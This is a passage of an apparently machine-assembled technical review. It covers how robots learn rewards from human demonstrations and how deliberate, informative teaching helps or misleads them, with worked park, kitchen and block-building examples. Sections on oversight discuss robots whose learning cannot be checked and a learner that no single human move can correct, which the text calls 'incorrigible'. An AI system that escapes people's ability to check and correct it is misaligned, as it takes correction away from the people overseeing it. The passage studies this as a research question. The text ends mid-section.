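# Instructing Human Teachers to Give Deliberately Informative Demonstrations to AI Systems

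## How machines learn from demonstrations, and what it means to teach them on purpose

Learning from demonstration is a way to program a machine by showing it how a person does a task. Cameras or software record the person, and an algorithm uses this record, called a demonstration, to determine how the machine should act. Engineers use the method when a task is easier to perform than to describe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning methods, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

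Most of the algorithms assume that the person is simply doing the task. But someone who knows that a machine is learning may, for example, exaggerate a movement or repeat the part that matters. Designers can also ask for such behaviour and explain how to produce it. This may help the machine learn the person's goal or mislead it, depending largely on how the algorithm interprets the demonstration.

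### A kitchen task in the terms of the field

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) explains the difference between doing and showing using the example of preparing raw chicken. A cook who just wants dinner works as efficiently as possible while keeping the raw meat away from other food, but a cook with a complete beginner watching might also make sure the beginner sees the hand-washing.

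To describe this task to a machine, researchers break it into states, actions and rewards. A state is the condition of the kitchen at one moment, such as when the chicken is on the board, the cook's hands are dirty and the lettuce is still whole. An action is anything the cook can do in that state, such as washing hands or reaching for the lettuce. A reward function scores states or actions to express what the person wants achieved. Suppose this cook's reward function subtracts one point for washing hands, because it takes time, and three points for touching lettuce with dirty hands.

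An action's immediate score can differ from its worth. Washing loses a point now but prevents the loss of three points a moment later. Researchers therefore use an action's value, which is the total reward from taking it and acting well from then on, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. Without that discount, washing first is worth two points more than going straight to the lettuce.

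### Copying the action or inferring the purpose

Behaviour cloning trains a machine to reproduce demonstrated actions without inferring their purpose. Engineers collect pairs of states and actions, choose a model such as a neural network, and adjust it until its output in each recorded state is close to what the person did. A machine trained this way on the chicken demonstration would learn something like "after putting down raw meat, turn to the tap".

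The method is simple and often works well. Its best-known weakness is that a small error takes the machine into a state slightly unlike any in the recordings, where its next error is likely to be larger. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, call this covariate shift. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) cites an analysis in which the error grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length quadruples the error. A machine with a low error on the recordings may therefore still fail in the kitchen, as *Physical AI* also points out. One remedy is to let the machine act, note where it ends up, and ask the person what to do there.

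Reward learning means inferring a reward function from human behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning is reward learning from demonstrations. The algorithm looks for a reward function under which the person's actions make sense, then works out its own best course of action under that function. Gammelli and colleagues compare this method with cloning on the same recordings of an expert driving across a city. Cloning learns to turn right at a particular junction and may fail at a junction where the expert never went. Inverse reinforcement learning can learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies to streets outside the recordings. In a kitchen with a broken tap, copying a person's turn towards the tap would not help, but a robot that has inferred a penalty for contaminated food could look for clean gloves.

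Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Washing one's hands after touching chicken fits a concern about contamination, but it also fits a dislike of sticky fingers or a fondness for running water. A reward function that scores everything at zero fits any behaviour. Algorithms therefore use extra criteria to choose among reward functions. Some choose one that separates the expert's behaviour from the alternatives by a wide margin, while others choose one that assumes as little as possible beyond the evidence. A helpful teacher could also reduce the ambiguity by choosing actions that make sense under one reward function and look odd under its rivals. This doesn't help a system that only clones behaviour, because it doesn't compare explanations. If the cook holds up both hands and scrubs them for a full minute to make the point about contamination, the system just learns to copy the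 scrubbing.

### The near-optimal demonstrator

Inferring a reward from someone's behaviour requires an assumption about how the reward produces the behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the three assumptions that most algorithms use. The simplest is that the person acts optimally. The second is that they act optimally apart from some noise. The third is that they seek reward while otherwise behaving as randomly as possible, partly because people of limited ability tend to avoid plans that a single mistake would ruin. All three assume that the person is doing the task and doing it nearly as well as possible.

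The noisy version usually takes the form of the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. Take the value of each available action, divide it by a noise parameter, and raise the number e (about 2.718) to that power. The probability of an action is its share of the total:

probability of an action = exp(value of that action ÷ noise) ÷ sum of exp(value ÷ noise) over all available actions

When the noise is near zero, the person almost always takes the best action, and as it grows very large, every action becomes about equally likely. (Some papers multiply by a "rationality" parameter instead of dividing by noise, so a higher number means a more reliable person.) In the kitchen, where washing is worth two points more than going straight to the lettuce, a noise of 1 gives an 88 per cent chance that the cook washes.

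The learner applies the rule in reverse, inferring the reward function from what the person does. Suppose it starts with even odds between the cook's real reward function and one in which only time matters, so that washing scores one point less than carrying on. Under the time-only function, the chance of a hand-wash is 27 per cent. Observing one wash then raises the probability of the real function from 50 to 77 per cent. If the designer had set the noise at 0.25, the same wash would have raised it to 98 per cent, and at 10 to only 54. The noise parameter therefore determines how strongly each action counts as evidence.

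The same formula can model other kinds of human input. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats a demonstration as a choice among everything the person could have done, and a comparison as a choice between two options. In its example, a robot has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. A person who picks the path around the rug over the path across it rules out reward functions on which crossing the rug is good. This comparison gives no information about whether reaching the goal is good, because both paths end there. A full demonstration of the path around the rug also rules out reward functions on which reaching the goal is bad, because the person could have gone elsewhere. For comparisons, the preference model is the assumed rule linking a person's reward function to which of two options they prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*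 (2023) reports that the softmax form of this model has proved useful but also has critics.

The critics have a point about demonstrations too. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the relation between what people want and what they do is much more complex than any of the standard models, and worry that the resulting inferences may be unsound. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a learner with the right model of an irrational person sometimes inferred the reward better than it would have from a rational one, and sometimes worse. Applying the softmax model to everyone harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person in a grid heads for a reward at the bottom because the reward at the top lies beyond their planning range, and a softmax learner concludes that the top reward cannot be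 much better. These people were simulated with known forms of irrationality, so the result shows how much a wrong model can harm inference, but not how real people depart from the softmax model.

Deliberate teaching is one such departure. The terms used here come from Milli and Dragan (2019), *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*. A literal teacher does the task well, whoever is watching, while a pedagogic teacher chooses actions to inform the learner. A literal learner interprets every demonstration as coming from a literal teacher, while a pedagogic learner (some papers say "pragmatic") assumes that the teacher is choosing actions to inform it. The softmax learner in the kitchen is literal. Formal models of teaching build the pedagogic teacher and learner from the literal ones. Milli and Dragan also warn that a designer who has a machine learn its objective from people, because objectives are hard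 to specify, may only be replacing that problem with the equally hard one of specifying how people behave.

### Four situations a demonstrator can be in

The terms "literal" and "pedagogic" describe how a teacher behaves, not what the teacher knows or has been asked to do. Studies differ in those last two respects more than their titles suggest.

An unaware demonstrator, such as a cook who happens to be filmed, does not know there is a learner. The standard assumption of near-optimal behavior suits such a person best, though even the cook may fall short of it. Jeon and colleagues describe this kind of information as leaked. For example, neatly aligned shoes by a front door are evidence that someone in the house cares about order, though nobody put them there to inform a robot.

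An aware demonstrator knows that a learner is watching or will receive the data, but nobody has asked them to teach. This knowledge alone may change what people do, as Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found with players of a bargaining game.

An uncoached teacher is someone who has been asked to teach but given no advice on how. Half the participants in Ho and colleagues' study were uncoached teachers. They read on-screen instructions to show a partner where a reward was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. The partner was supposedly another person, so participants may have taught differently than they would teach a machine.

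A guided teacher also receives teaching guidance, which is explicit instruction on how to choose examples or demonstrations. The term comes from *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014), which derives the instructions from what would be most informative for a particular learning algorithm. For instance, if a program has to find the cut-off between two categories on a scale, the best lesson is the two examples closest to the cut-off, one on either side. The guidance stays the same whatever concept the person is teaching, but it depends on the algorithm, so advice that suits one algorithm may be poor for another.

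The distinction between uncoached and guided teachers is the easiest to overlook. Cakmak and Thomaz preserve it by comparing guided teachers with people they motivated to teach efficiently but did not tell how. Comparing guided teachers with unaware demonstrators would not separate the effects of knowing about the learner, wanting to teach it, and knowing how. An earlier scheme, in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, sorts teachers by role. Some are unaware, some provide a batch of data, some answer the learner's questions, and some choose the best examples based on the learner's progress. This scheme is useful for designing an interface, but it does not record whether anyone told the teacher how to choose examples.

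Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, note that examples chosen for teaching work best when the learner knows they were chosen to teach. The same guidance to teachers could therefore have different effects on a literal learner and a pedagogic one.

### Help and distortion

Teaching helps when the learner infers a reward function closer to what the person wants than the one it would have inferred if the person had simply done the task. It distorts when the inferred reward function is further away than that.

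The effect of a teaching gesture depends on which alternatives the learner is considering. Suppose the literal learner in the kitchen example has a third candidate besides the real reward function and the time-only one: a washing function, which treats hand-washing as good in itself, so that another wash always scores one point more than carrying on. If the three start out equally likely and noise is again 1, one wash makes the real function the most likely, at 47 per cent, with the washing function at 39. The cook then washes a second time for emphasis. Because a second wash wastes time under the real function, the learner's belief in that function falls to 28 per cent, and its belief in the washing function rises to 63. A human onlooker would probably have taken the repetition as a hint about hygiene. If the washing function had not been a candidate, the second wash would have changed nothing,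 since it is equally pointless under the other two.

Distortion can also arise when a learner reads too much into ordinary behaviour. In an example from Milli and Dragan, a robot has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. A literal teacher who is allowed on the grass may still happen to take the pavement. A pedagogic learner assumes that the teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so it wrongly concludes that grass is forbidden. A literal learner would lean the same way, but with less confidence.

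Researchers measure how close a learner gets to the true reward function in different ways. Ho and colleagues gave each feature of the task a numerical weight and measured the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. Milli and Dragan counted how often the learner's best guess among eight possible reward functions was exactly right. A learner can improve on the first measure without ever guessing exactly right, as the second requires. Both measures depend on knowing the true reward function, which experimenters know because they assigned it but which nobody knows outside the laboratory.

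A machine can also behave well without having inferred the correct reward function. Gammelli and colleagues describe a result for reward functions that are weighted sums of features, such as minutes spent and surfaces contaminated. If a machine's behaviour produces nearly the same total of each feature as the expert's, the machine scores nearly as well as the expert on the true function, even if it has learned a different one. This is reassuring for a robot that stays in one kitchen, but the difference between the two functions may start to show in a new kitchen, where the features come in other combinations.

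### Why oversight is a separate question

Oversight is people's ability to check what a system has learned and to correct it. A robot might infer the cook's reward function exactly but give the cook no way to find that out. That robot may well be less safe to have in the house than one that gets the function badly wrong in a way anyone could notice and correct within a minute.

People's impressions of how well a robot is learning are a poor substitute for checking what it has learned. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Engagement Communication on Learning from Demonstration* (2020), participants taught robots that had no learning algorithm but gave different signs of being engaged in the lesson. Participants' mean rating of the robot's intelligence in learning ranged from 2.10 for the lowest-rated version to 5.63 for the highest. Signs of engagement also raised their expectations of how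 well the robot would do afterwards.

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a more serious attempt to make learning visible. In one experiment, a robot displayed what it was learning on a monitor, through an augmented-reality headset and a vibrating wristband, or not at all. Participants could correct it at any time. They rated the robots with explicit displays as easier to understand, more trustworthy and better at learning. Given the engagement study, these ratings alone cannot establish that people understood what the robot had learned. Cakmak and Thomaz took a more direct approach and let their teachers test the learner on examples at any point in the lesson.

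Robots also learn from corrections. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice like any other. The person could have let it continue but preferred that it stop, so the robot should infer that its plan scored badly. That inference depends on the person having a good reason to press the button. A cook who misjudges what the robot has learned may stop it when it was about to do the right thing, and the robot will then wrongly infer that its plan was bad.

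## Theory: how an informative teacher chooses and what a learner can conclude

Milli and Dragan's example of the robot and the grass is simple enough to work through by hand, and it can be used to compare all the main theories of teaching. A person crosses a park by one of two equally long paths, one over the grass and one along the pavement, while a robot watches. The robot knows that walking on the pavement is always allowed, but it doesn't know whether walking on the grass is. It starts by giving each possibility a probability of one half.

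A literal teacher never takes the grass when it is forbidden and takes it half the time when it is allowed, since they then have no reason to prefer either path. A literal learner that sees the teacher on the grass therefore knows that grass is allowed. If the learner sees the teacher on the pavement, it can't be certain of the rule. That choice has a probability of 1 if grass is forbidden and 1/2 if it is allowed, so the odds are two to one and the learner's belief in "forbidden" rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

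The pavement counts as evidence only because the learner assumes that the rule influenced the choice. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) uses the term strong sampling for a teacher who picks at random among the examples that fit the rule. If few examples fit a rule, seeing one of them then makes that rule more likely. Under weak sampling, someone picks a path at random, regardless of the rule, and then labels it as allowed or not. Hearing that the pavement is allowed would then leave the robot's belief at one half, where it started.

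### The teaching equation

A helpful teacher doesn't choose examples in either of these ways. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with even numbers. If examples are drawn at random with replacement, the set 2, 2, 2 is as likely as the set 2, 18, 202, but a beginner shown the first set would probably conclude that "even" means "two".

Shafto and colleagues turned the helpful teacher's choice into an equation. For each available example, the teacher works out how strongly the learner would believe the truth after seeing it, and then chooses examples according to that belief raised to a power:

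probability of an example = (learner's belief in the truth after it)^power ÷ sum of (learner's belief in the truth)^power over all examples

With a power of zero, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the truth. As the power grows, the teacher comes closer to always picking the best one. Shafto and colleagues used a power of 1 for all their results, which makes the probability of picking an example proportional to how strongly the learner would then believe the truth. They did not assume the teacher always picks the best example, because a teacher rarely knows exactly what the learner believed beforehand, and an example that is perfect for one learner may be poor for a slightly different one.

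Suppose that grass is allowed in the park. Taking the grass would raise the literal learner's belief in the truth to 1, and taking the pavement would leave it at 1/3. A pedagogic teacher with a power of 1 chooses between the paths in proportion to these beliefs and so takes the grass 3/4 of the time. With a power of 2, the teacher takes the grass 9/10 of the time. If grass is forbidden, the teacher can still take only the pavement.

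A pedagogic learner uses the same rule of inference as the literal learner but assumes that the teacher chooses demonstrations to be informative. Such a teacher walks on the pavement with probability 1 if grass is forbidden and only 1/4 if it is allowed, so the learner's belief in "forbidden" rises to 4/5. Both learners saw the same demonstration, so the pedagogic learner's extra confidence comes only from expecting the teacher to help.

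This reasoning can continue for further rounds. A teacher who expects the learner to reach 4/5 takes the grass 5/6 of the time when it is allowed, so a learner who sees the teacher take the pavement can believe with probability 6/7 that the grass is forbidden. In the next round, the teacher's figure rises to 7/8 and the learner's to 8/9. In the limit, the learner can be certain from the teacher's choice of path whether the grass is allowed. Shafto and colleagues define teaching and learning by the point at which further rounds change nothing, but they do not assume that people work through the rounds in their heads. There can be several such points, and the initial distribution of examples determines which one the rounds reach.

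Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, showed that with a power of 1 and even starting odds, the calculation only requires repeatedly rescaling a table of probabilities with a row for each example and a column for each concept. Each round rescales every row to add up to one, then every column. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) works through a case with two concepts in which, as in the park, only one of the examples is ambiguous, and the repeated rescaling removes the ambiguity entirely. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) places the same procedure within optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities from one distribution to another as efficiently as possible. In that version, the teacher and learner must start with the same probabilities and agree on which examples fit which concepts. Yang and colleagues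 also prove that, however much the teacher and learner reason about each other, perfect communication needs at least as many distinct examples as concepts, so a person with two paths can never perfectly convey which of three rules applies.

Shafto and colleagues tested the equation with a game in which a teacher knows where a rectangle lies on a board and marks points inside or outside it. The model predicts that two inside points should go in opposite corners and that outside points should lie just beyond the edge. Eighteen students played the teacher. After correction for area, 87 per cent of the inside points were in the corners, and 97 per cent of the outside points were in the band nearest the rectangle. Students who played the learner and were told that a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with the two inside points near the corners. No partner was present, so the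 students were responding to the idea of a teacher or learner and not to anything the other person did. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples* still uses the model. Its teacher shows a necklace to convey which bead patterns a village likes, and the equation favours necklaces that fit few other sets of patterns.

### From single examples to demonstrations

Ho and colleagues replaced the concept with a reward function and the example with a whole course of action. Their calculation has three steps. The first multiplies the softmax probabilities of the individual actions to get the probability of the whole course of action under each reward function. The second is the literal learner's inference, and the third is the teaching equation:

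probability of showing a course of action = (literal learner's belief in the true reward function after it)^power ÷ sum of the same quantity over all courses of action

They stop after one round, so their teacher expects a literal learner.

Repeating a demonstration strengthens the learner's belief because the first step multiplies probabilities. Suppose that grass is forbidden and the person crosses the park twice, both times on the pavement. A literal learner treats these as two separate choices, each with a probability of 1/2 if grass were allowed, and its belief in "forbidden" reaches 4/5. A third crossing raises it to 8/9. A person who only wanted to reach the other side would have no reason to come back. The model therefore predicts that teachers will make loops and detours when the penalty for extra steps is small. It also predicts that when two routes to a goal are equally short,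 a teacher will choose the one that passes fewer rival goals. People did both in experiments by Ho and colleagues.

However, the equation has no term for effort or for how odd an action would look. Suppose the park also has ten benches, and a literal teacher sits on each of them one per cent of the time under either rule. Seeing the teacher sit on a bench gives the learner no information, so its belief in the true rule stays at one half. That is still higher than the 1/3 it would reach if the teacher walked on the pavement when grass is allowed, and there are ten benches to choose from. A teacher who follows the equation with a power of 1 therefore teaches badly, sitting on a bench 79 per cent of the time when grass is allowed and 88 per cent of the time when it is forbidden.

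Modellers have several ways to prevent this. Ho and colleagues consider only courses of action that are under a maximum length and that someone doing the task would take with more than a minimum probability. Ouyang and Frank, whose teachers convey text patterns through example strings, build in a preference for fewer and shorter examples. For their work with human data, Milli and Dragan use a teacher who receives the ordinary rewards of the task plus a bonus whenever the learner's belief in the truth increases. The size of the bonus determines how much effort the teacher will make. These additions matter for predicting what a person will do when asked to teach, since a learner that expects the wrong amount of effort will misread the demonstration.

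### The smallest set that leaves no doubt

An older branch of theory asks how few examples a teacher could possibly need. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, call a list of labelled examples a teaching sequence for a concept if no other concept under consideration fits all of them. The teaching dimension of a class of concepts is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for whichever concept needs the most:

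teaching dimension = maximum over concepts of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for that concept)

The sequence has to work for every learner that rules out concepts contradicted by the examples. This requirement prevents the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code in which, say, the first example stands for the number of the right concept.

Their formula for conjunctions gives an idea of the numbers. A conjunction is a rule that holds when several conditions are all true. Suppose the robot records five yes-or-no facts about each day, and the grass is open when it is dry and light, whatever the other three facts are. If r is the number of conditions that matter and n the number of facts, and if the conditions are never negated, then

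teaching dimension = min(r + 1, n)

which here is three. The first example is a dry, light day on which the other three facts are all false and the grass is open, which proves that none of those three is required. The second is a day that differs only in being wet, with the grass closed, and the third differs from the first only in being dark. No shorter list would do. Without the open day, the learner could not exclude a rule that requires all five facts, and each closed day can prove the need for only one condition. If conditions may also be negated, as in "no football match today", the teacher needs a second open day with the irrelevant facts reversed, and the formula becomes min(r + 2, n + 1).

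For rectangles on a flat grid, Goldman and Kearns find that the teacher needs six points: two opposite corners and four points just outside the edges. The students in the rectangle game had only two points, which are enough if the learner assumes that they are opposite corners. The four additional points guarantee that the learner can identify the rectangle without this assumption. If the teacher had instead placed the two points anywhere inside the rectangle, a learner who assumed they were corners would infer a rectangle that is too small.

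A learner that doesn't count on the teacher's help can need many more examples. Suppose a park has 100 lawns, at most one of which is closed. One example can teach that lawn 37 is closed. Teaching that every lawn is open takes 100, because each open lawn rules out only one alternative. A learner that assumed the teacher was choosing helpful examples could stop after the first open lawn, since a helpful teacher would have pointed out a closed one. In later versions of the theory, the teacher and learner can both use such knowledge without a private code, and teaching a conjunction then takes only two examples, however many facts there are.

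In the original park, a demonstration can never prove that grass is forbidden, because every path the person could take under that rule is also permitted when grass is allowed. "Forbidden" therefore has no teaching sequence, and the teaching dimension is infinite. Yang and colleagues use a case with this structure to show why teaching needs a probabilistic measure, since a learner that weighs probabilities still learns something when the person stays on the pavement. A person who could point at the grass and shake their head could teach the rule with one labelled example. Prohibitions are hard to teach by demonstration because demonstrations show only what the person does.

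Finding the shortest teaching sequence is hard. Goldman and Kearns show that it is equivalent to covering a set of objects with as few given subsets as possible. No fast method for finding the minimum is known, but repeatedly choosing the subset that covers the most remaining objects comes fairly close. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, apply this idea to reward functions that are weighted sums of features. Each piece of feedback excludes some possible weights. Their algorithm first picks the environments where feedback can exclude the most weights, then picks the feedback to give there. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several reward functions possible.

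In the park example, if the path over the grass were much longer than the pavement, everyone would take the pavement whether or not grass was forbidden, and the robot would learn nothing about the rule however long it watched. If the path were a short cut, a single person taking the pavement would be strong evidence that grass is forbidden. A literal teacher in the second park is therefore more informative than a pedagogic teacher in the first. Larian and colleagues also found that with only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights more than comparisons between two courses of action did. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most.

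A teacher can also adapt to the learner's progress. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) compares two programs that teach another program to drive in a simulator. The first has the learner's exact update rule and always picks the demonstration that moves the learner's settings closest to the target. The second has only a rough estimate of how the learner currently drives, yet it did nearly as well, and both taught far faster than randomly chosen demonstrations. Both show only ordinary good driving, without exaggeration. They choose the situation and, where several good courses of action exist, the most useful one. The second program's result is encouraging for human teachers, who can often see which manoeuvre a pupil gets wrong but can't be expected to know a learner's internal settings.

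### When teaching follows from a shared payoff

The teaching equation and the teaching dimension both assume that the teacher wants to teach. Assistance games explain why someone would. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced these games, which are also known by that title. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The formal description has no term for teaching and includes only the states, each player's actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the possible reward functions, the starting probabilities and the discount on later rewards.

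Suppose that the robot in the park makes one delivery of its own after watching the person cross. Taking the grass earns the pair one point if it is allowed and loses them one if it is forbidden, and the pavement earns nothing. A robot that has seen the person take the pavement will take it too. If grass is allowed, a literal teacher takes it only half the time, so the pair earns half a point on average. A person who cares about the robot's delivery will teach without being asked, by always taking the grass when it is allowed, and the pair earns the full point.

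The shared reward also determines how much inconvenience the person should accept in order to teach. If the grass were the less pleasant path, the person should still take it as long as the inconvenience is less than the one point the robot stands to gain. With ten deliveries ahead, they should accept up to ten times as much. The teaching equation sets no such limit, which is why its teacher chose the benches.

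The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) summarises the original results. In an optimal solution, the person may actively teach and the robot may actively learn, and a person who acts as if alone can do worse than one who takes the robot into account. Simply doing the task well may therefore not be the best behaviour when the demonstrator has a stake in what the robot learns.

Solving these games is difficult because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. The first general method had to search a set of actions that grew exponentially with the number of possible reward functions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed that exponential factor by exploiting the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. This made larger games solvable. In the solutions,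 the person taught, the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching, and the pair earned more reward. Because the person's behavior was computed too, these solutions show what would be best for the pair but not whether real people act that way.

### Which mistake costs more

A designer usually cannot tell whether the people supplying demonstrations will be literal or pedagogic. Milli and Dragan prove a result about what happens when the learner assumes the wrong one. It applies to any game in which the teacher and learner share a payoff, and it rests on two conditions. Each learner must be the best possible response to the teacher it expects. The pedagogic teacher must do at least as well with a literal learner as the literal teacher does. The proof takes three lines:

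1. A pedagogic teacher does at least as well with a pedagogic learner as with a literal one, because the pedagogic learner is the best response to that teacher.
2. With a literal learner, a pedagogic teacher does at least as well as a literal one, by the second condition.
3. A literal teacher does at least as well with a literal learner as with a pedagogic one, because the literal learner is the best response to that teacher.

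Together, these results rank all four pairs, from a pedagogic teacher with a pedagogic learner at the top to a literal teacher with a pedagogic learner at the bottom. A learner that wrongly assumes its teacher is pedagogic therefore never does better than one that wrongly assumes its teacher is literal.

Checking this on the park example requires a way to score each pair. One possible score is the natural logarithm of the learner's final belief in the truth, averaged over the two rules and over what the teacher might do. With the literal pair, if grass is forbidden, the learner sees the pavement and gives the truth a probability of 2/3, which scores −0.41. If grass is allowed, half the time the learner sees the grass and is certain of the truth, which scores 0. The other half, the learner sees the pavement and gives the truth a probability of 1/3, which scores −1.10. The average is −0.55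 for that rule and −0.48 over both rules. The table shows this score for all four pairs, followed by two other scores.

| Teacher and learner | Mean log of belief in the truth | Mean belief in the truth | Best guess correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic teacher, pedagogic learner | −0.31 | 0.80 | 87.5% |
| Pedagogic teacher, literal learner | −0.34 | 0.75 | 87.5% |
| Literal teacher, literal learner | −0.48 | 0.67 | 75% |
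| Literal teacher, pedagogic learner | −0.51 | 0.70 | 75% |

The logarithmic score follows the ranking, but the mean belief does not, because the worst pair on the list overtakes the literal pair. The theorem doesn't cover the mean belief because it requires updating by Bayes' rule to be the best response to the score, and here it isn't. After seeing a literal teacher on the pavement, a learner knows that "forbidden" is right two times in three. If its score is the belief it placed on the truth, it does better by moving all its belief to "forbidden", which would raise its average to 0.75. The pedagogic learner's belief of 4/5 is a mistaken inference about a literal teacher, but it raises this score too. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors so heavily that the correct belief, 2/3, does best.

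This matters because mean belief is a natural thing to measure. Yang and colleagues propose it, under the name Transmission Index, as a general measure of how well a teacher and learner communicate. Someone who compared learners by it could conclude that overconfidence is an improvement. Milli and Dragan instead use the share of correct best guesses, for which Bayes' rule is a best response. By that measure, the ranking holds in the park example, with two ties. Both learners guess "forbidden" whenever they see the pavement, so only the teacher affects the result.

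On the logarithmic score, replacing the literal teacher with a pedagogic one gains 0.14 if the learner is literal and 0.20 if it is pedagogic. Replacing the literal learner with a pedagogic one gains 0.03 if the teacher is pedagogic and loses 0.04 if the teacher is literal. With a mixed group of teachers, the pedagogic learner therefore scores better on average only if more than 57 per cent of them are pedagogic. These figures are specific to this example, because the theorem fixes only the order of the scores and not the gaps between them. But they fit Milli and Dragan's suggestion that it may be better to help people teach, perhaps by giving them a simpler robot, than to build a robot that expects teaching.

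The second line of the proof is the most open to doubt. It assumes that a person who tries to teach does no worse than one who doesn't. This assumption fails in the park with ten benches, where, with a literal learner, the literal teacher scores −0.50 and the teacher who follows the equation scores −0.63. A person who is mistaken about what a machine finds informative could also do worse by trying to teach. The results of Milli and Dragan's test on human demonstrations also departed from the predicted order, because of differences between people and the model.

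### When nothing a person does can correct a literal learner

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that the ranking leaves out whether the person can still steer the robot. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, the person places the third, and the robot places the last. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

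The robot's problem is the park again. Someone who wants the low shape has only one sensible move, the side, just as someone who may not walk on the grass has only the pavement. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either. If a literal learner begins with a belief b in the low shape and sees a block go to the side, its new belief is

b ÷ (b + (1 − b) × 1/2) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

When b is one half, this equals the 2/3 from the park example. The figure is an upper limit because it assumes the person never makes a mistake, and assuming more noise lowers it.

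If b is below 1/3, the ceiling is below one half, and the person cannot avoid the tall shape. If they place their block at the side, the robot still considers the tall shape more likely and puts the last block on top. If they place their block on top, the robot takes this as proof of the tall shape and puts the last block at the side. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term. The restriction to the short term matters because the builder has only one move, whereas in the park a starting belief of 0.2 would pass one half after three crossings on the pavement.

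The same upper limit applies whenever every good action under one goal is also good under another. In Lazarski and Fisac's general formula, the learner's belief depends on how many equally good actions each goal allows.

A pedagogic robot can exceed this limit by considering what a person would do if they expected a slightly noisy literal robot. Suppose b is 0.2 and the noise is 1. After a block on top, the literal robot is certain that the person wants the tall shape, and it makes the wrong move 12 per cent of the time. After a block at the side, it is unsure, and 34 per cent of the time it makes the move that would spoil the tall shape. Someone who wants the tall shape therefore scores an average of 0.44 points more by starting on top, even though both moves are equally good for the building itself. A block at the side then signals the low shape, and a pedagogic robot that expects a perfectly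 consistent person infers this with certainty, whatever it believed at the start.

They prove this for what they call action-separable assistance games, in which no two goals share a best signalling action and the pair can still earn as much after the signal as if the robot had known the goal from the start. For these games, one round of reasoning about a literal learner gives the best possible pair of strategies, which can be computed quickly. The park delivery example meets both conditions as long as the two paths are equally good. If the person disliked walking on the grass, signalling would reduce what the pair could earn, and the theorem would no longer apply. It also doesn't apply when one action is the best signal for two goals.

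The same ranking holds in the block game. If one person in five wants the low shape and the robot knows this, a pedagogic person and a pedagogic robot average 2.0 points. A literal robot averages 1.6 with either kind of person, and a pedagogic robot with a literal person averages 1.2. Replacing a literal robot with a pedagogic one raises the score of people who want the low shape from 0 to 2, even if they have never thought about teaching, because starting at the side was their only sensible move anyway. However, people who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side drop from 2 points to 0.

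But these people could have gotten what they wanted with a different move, while the low-shape builders facing a literal robot had no such move. Lazarski and Fisac value this difference, arguing that pedagogic interpretation makes a robot more responsive to people's actions even when its model of them is inaccurate. The argument is persuasive when people know how the robot interprets each move, but weaker when they don't, because the robot may confidently misunderstand them.

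People may also not discover the convention on their own. The advantage of starting on top depends on the imagined literal robot making mistakes, and it shrinks from 0.44 points to 0.0025 if the robot's noise falls from 1 to 0.1. The theorem handles this by assuming a person who acts on any advantage, however small. An ordinary builder would hardly notice so small an advantage, but could easily follow an instruction to start on top when they want the tall shape. Lazarski and Fisac tested their method by calculation over a range of starting beliefs and noise levels, without human builders.

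## Experiments on people who show a task instead of doing it

People find some informative moves without any advice. The clearest evidence comes from two experiments that Ho and colleagues published in 2016, in which people moved a marker around a small grid. Some just did the task, and others were told to show it to a partner but given no advice on how to teach.

### Choosing a route to a goal

For the first experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and lost one to missing data. One of three possible goals on the grid held the reward. Everyone first had to find it by trial and error for some rounds. Then one group read where the reward was and earned a bonus for each reward they reached. The other group read "Show your partner that the reward is at location X", with the location filled in, and earned a bonus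 based on how well a randomly matched partner did after seeing their moves.

The route a person takes can affect how sure the learner is of the goal, even though reaching the goal is enough to identify it. A smaller grid shows why. It is three squares wide and two high, with a goal in each top corner, and the person starts in the middle of the bottom row. The person can reach the left goal by going up and then left, or left and then up. If the learner starts with even odds and expects a wrong move one time in ten, with all wrong moves equally likely, the first route raises its belief in the left goal to 95 per cent and the second to 98. The second route is stronger evidence because someone who wanted the right goal would have to make two mistakes to take it, but only one to take the first.

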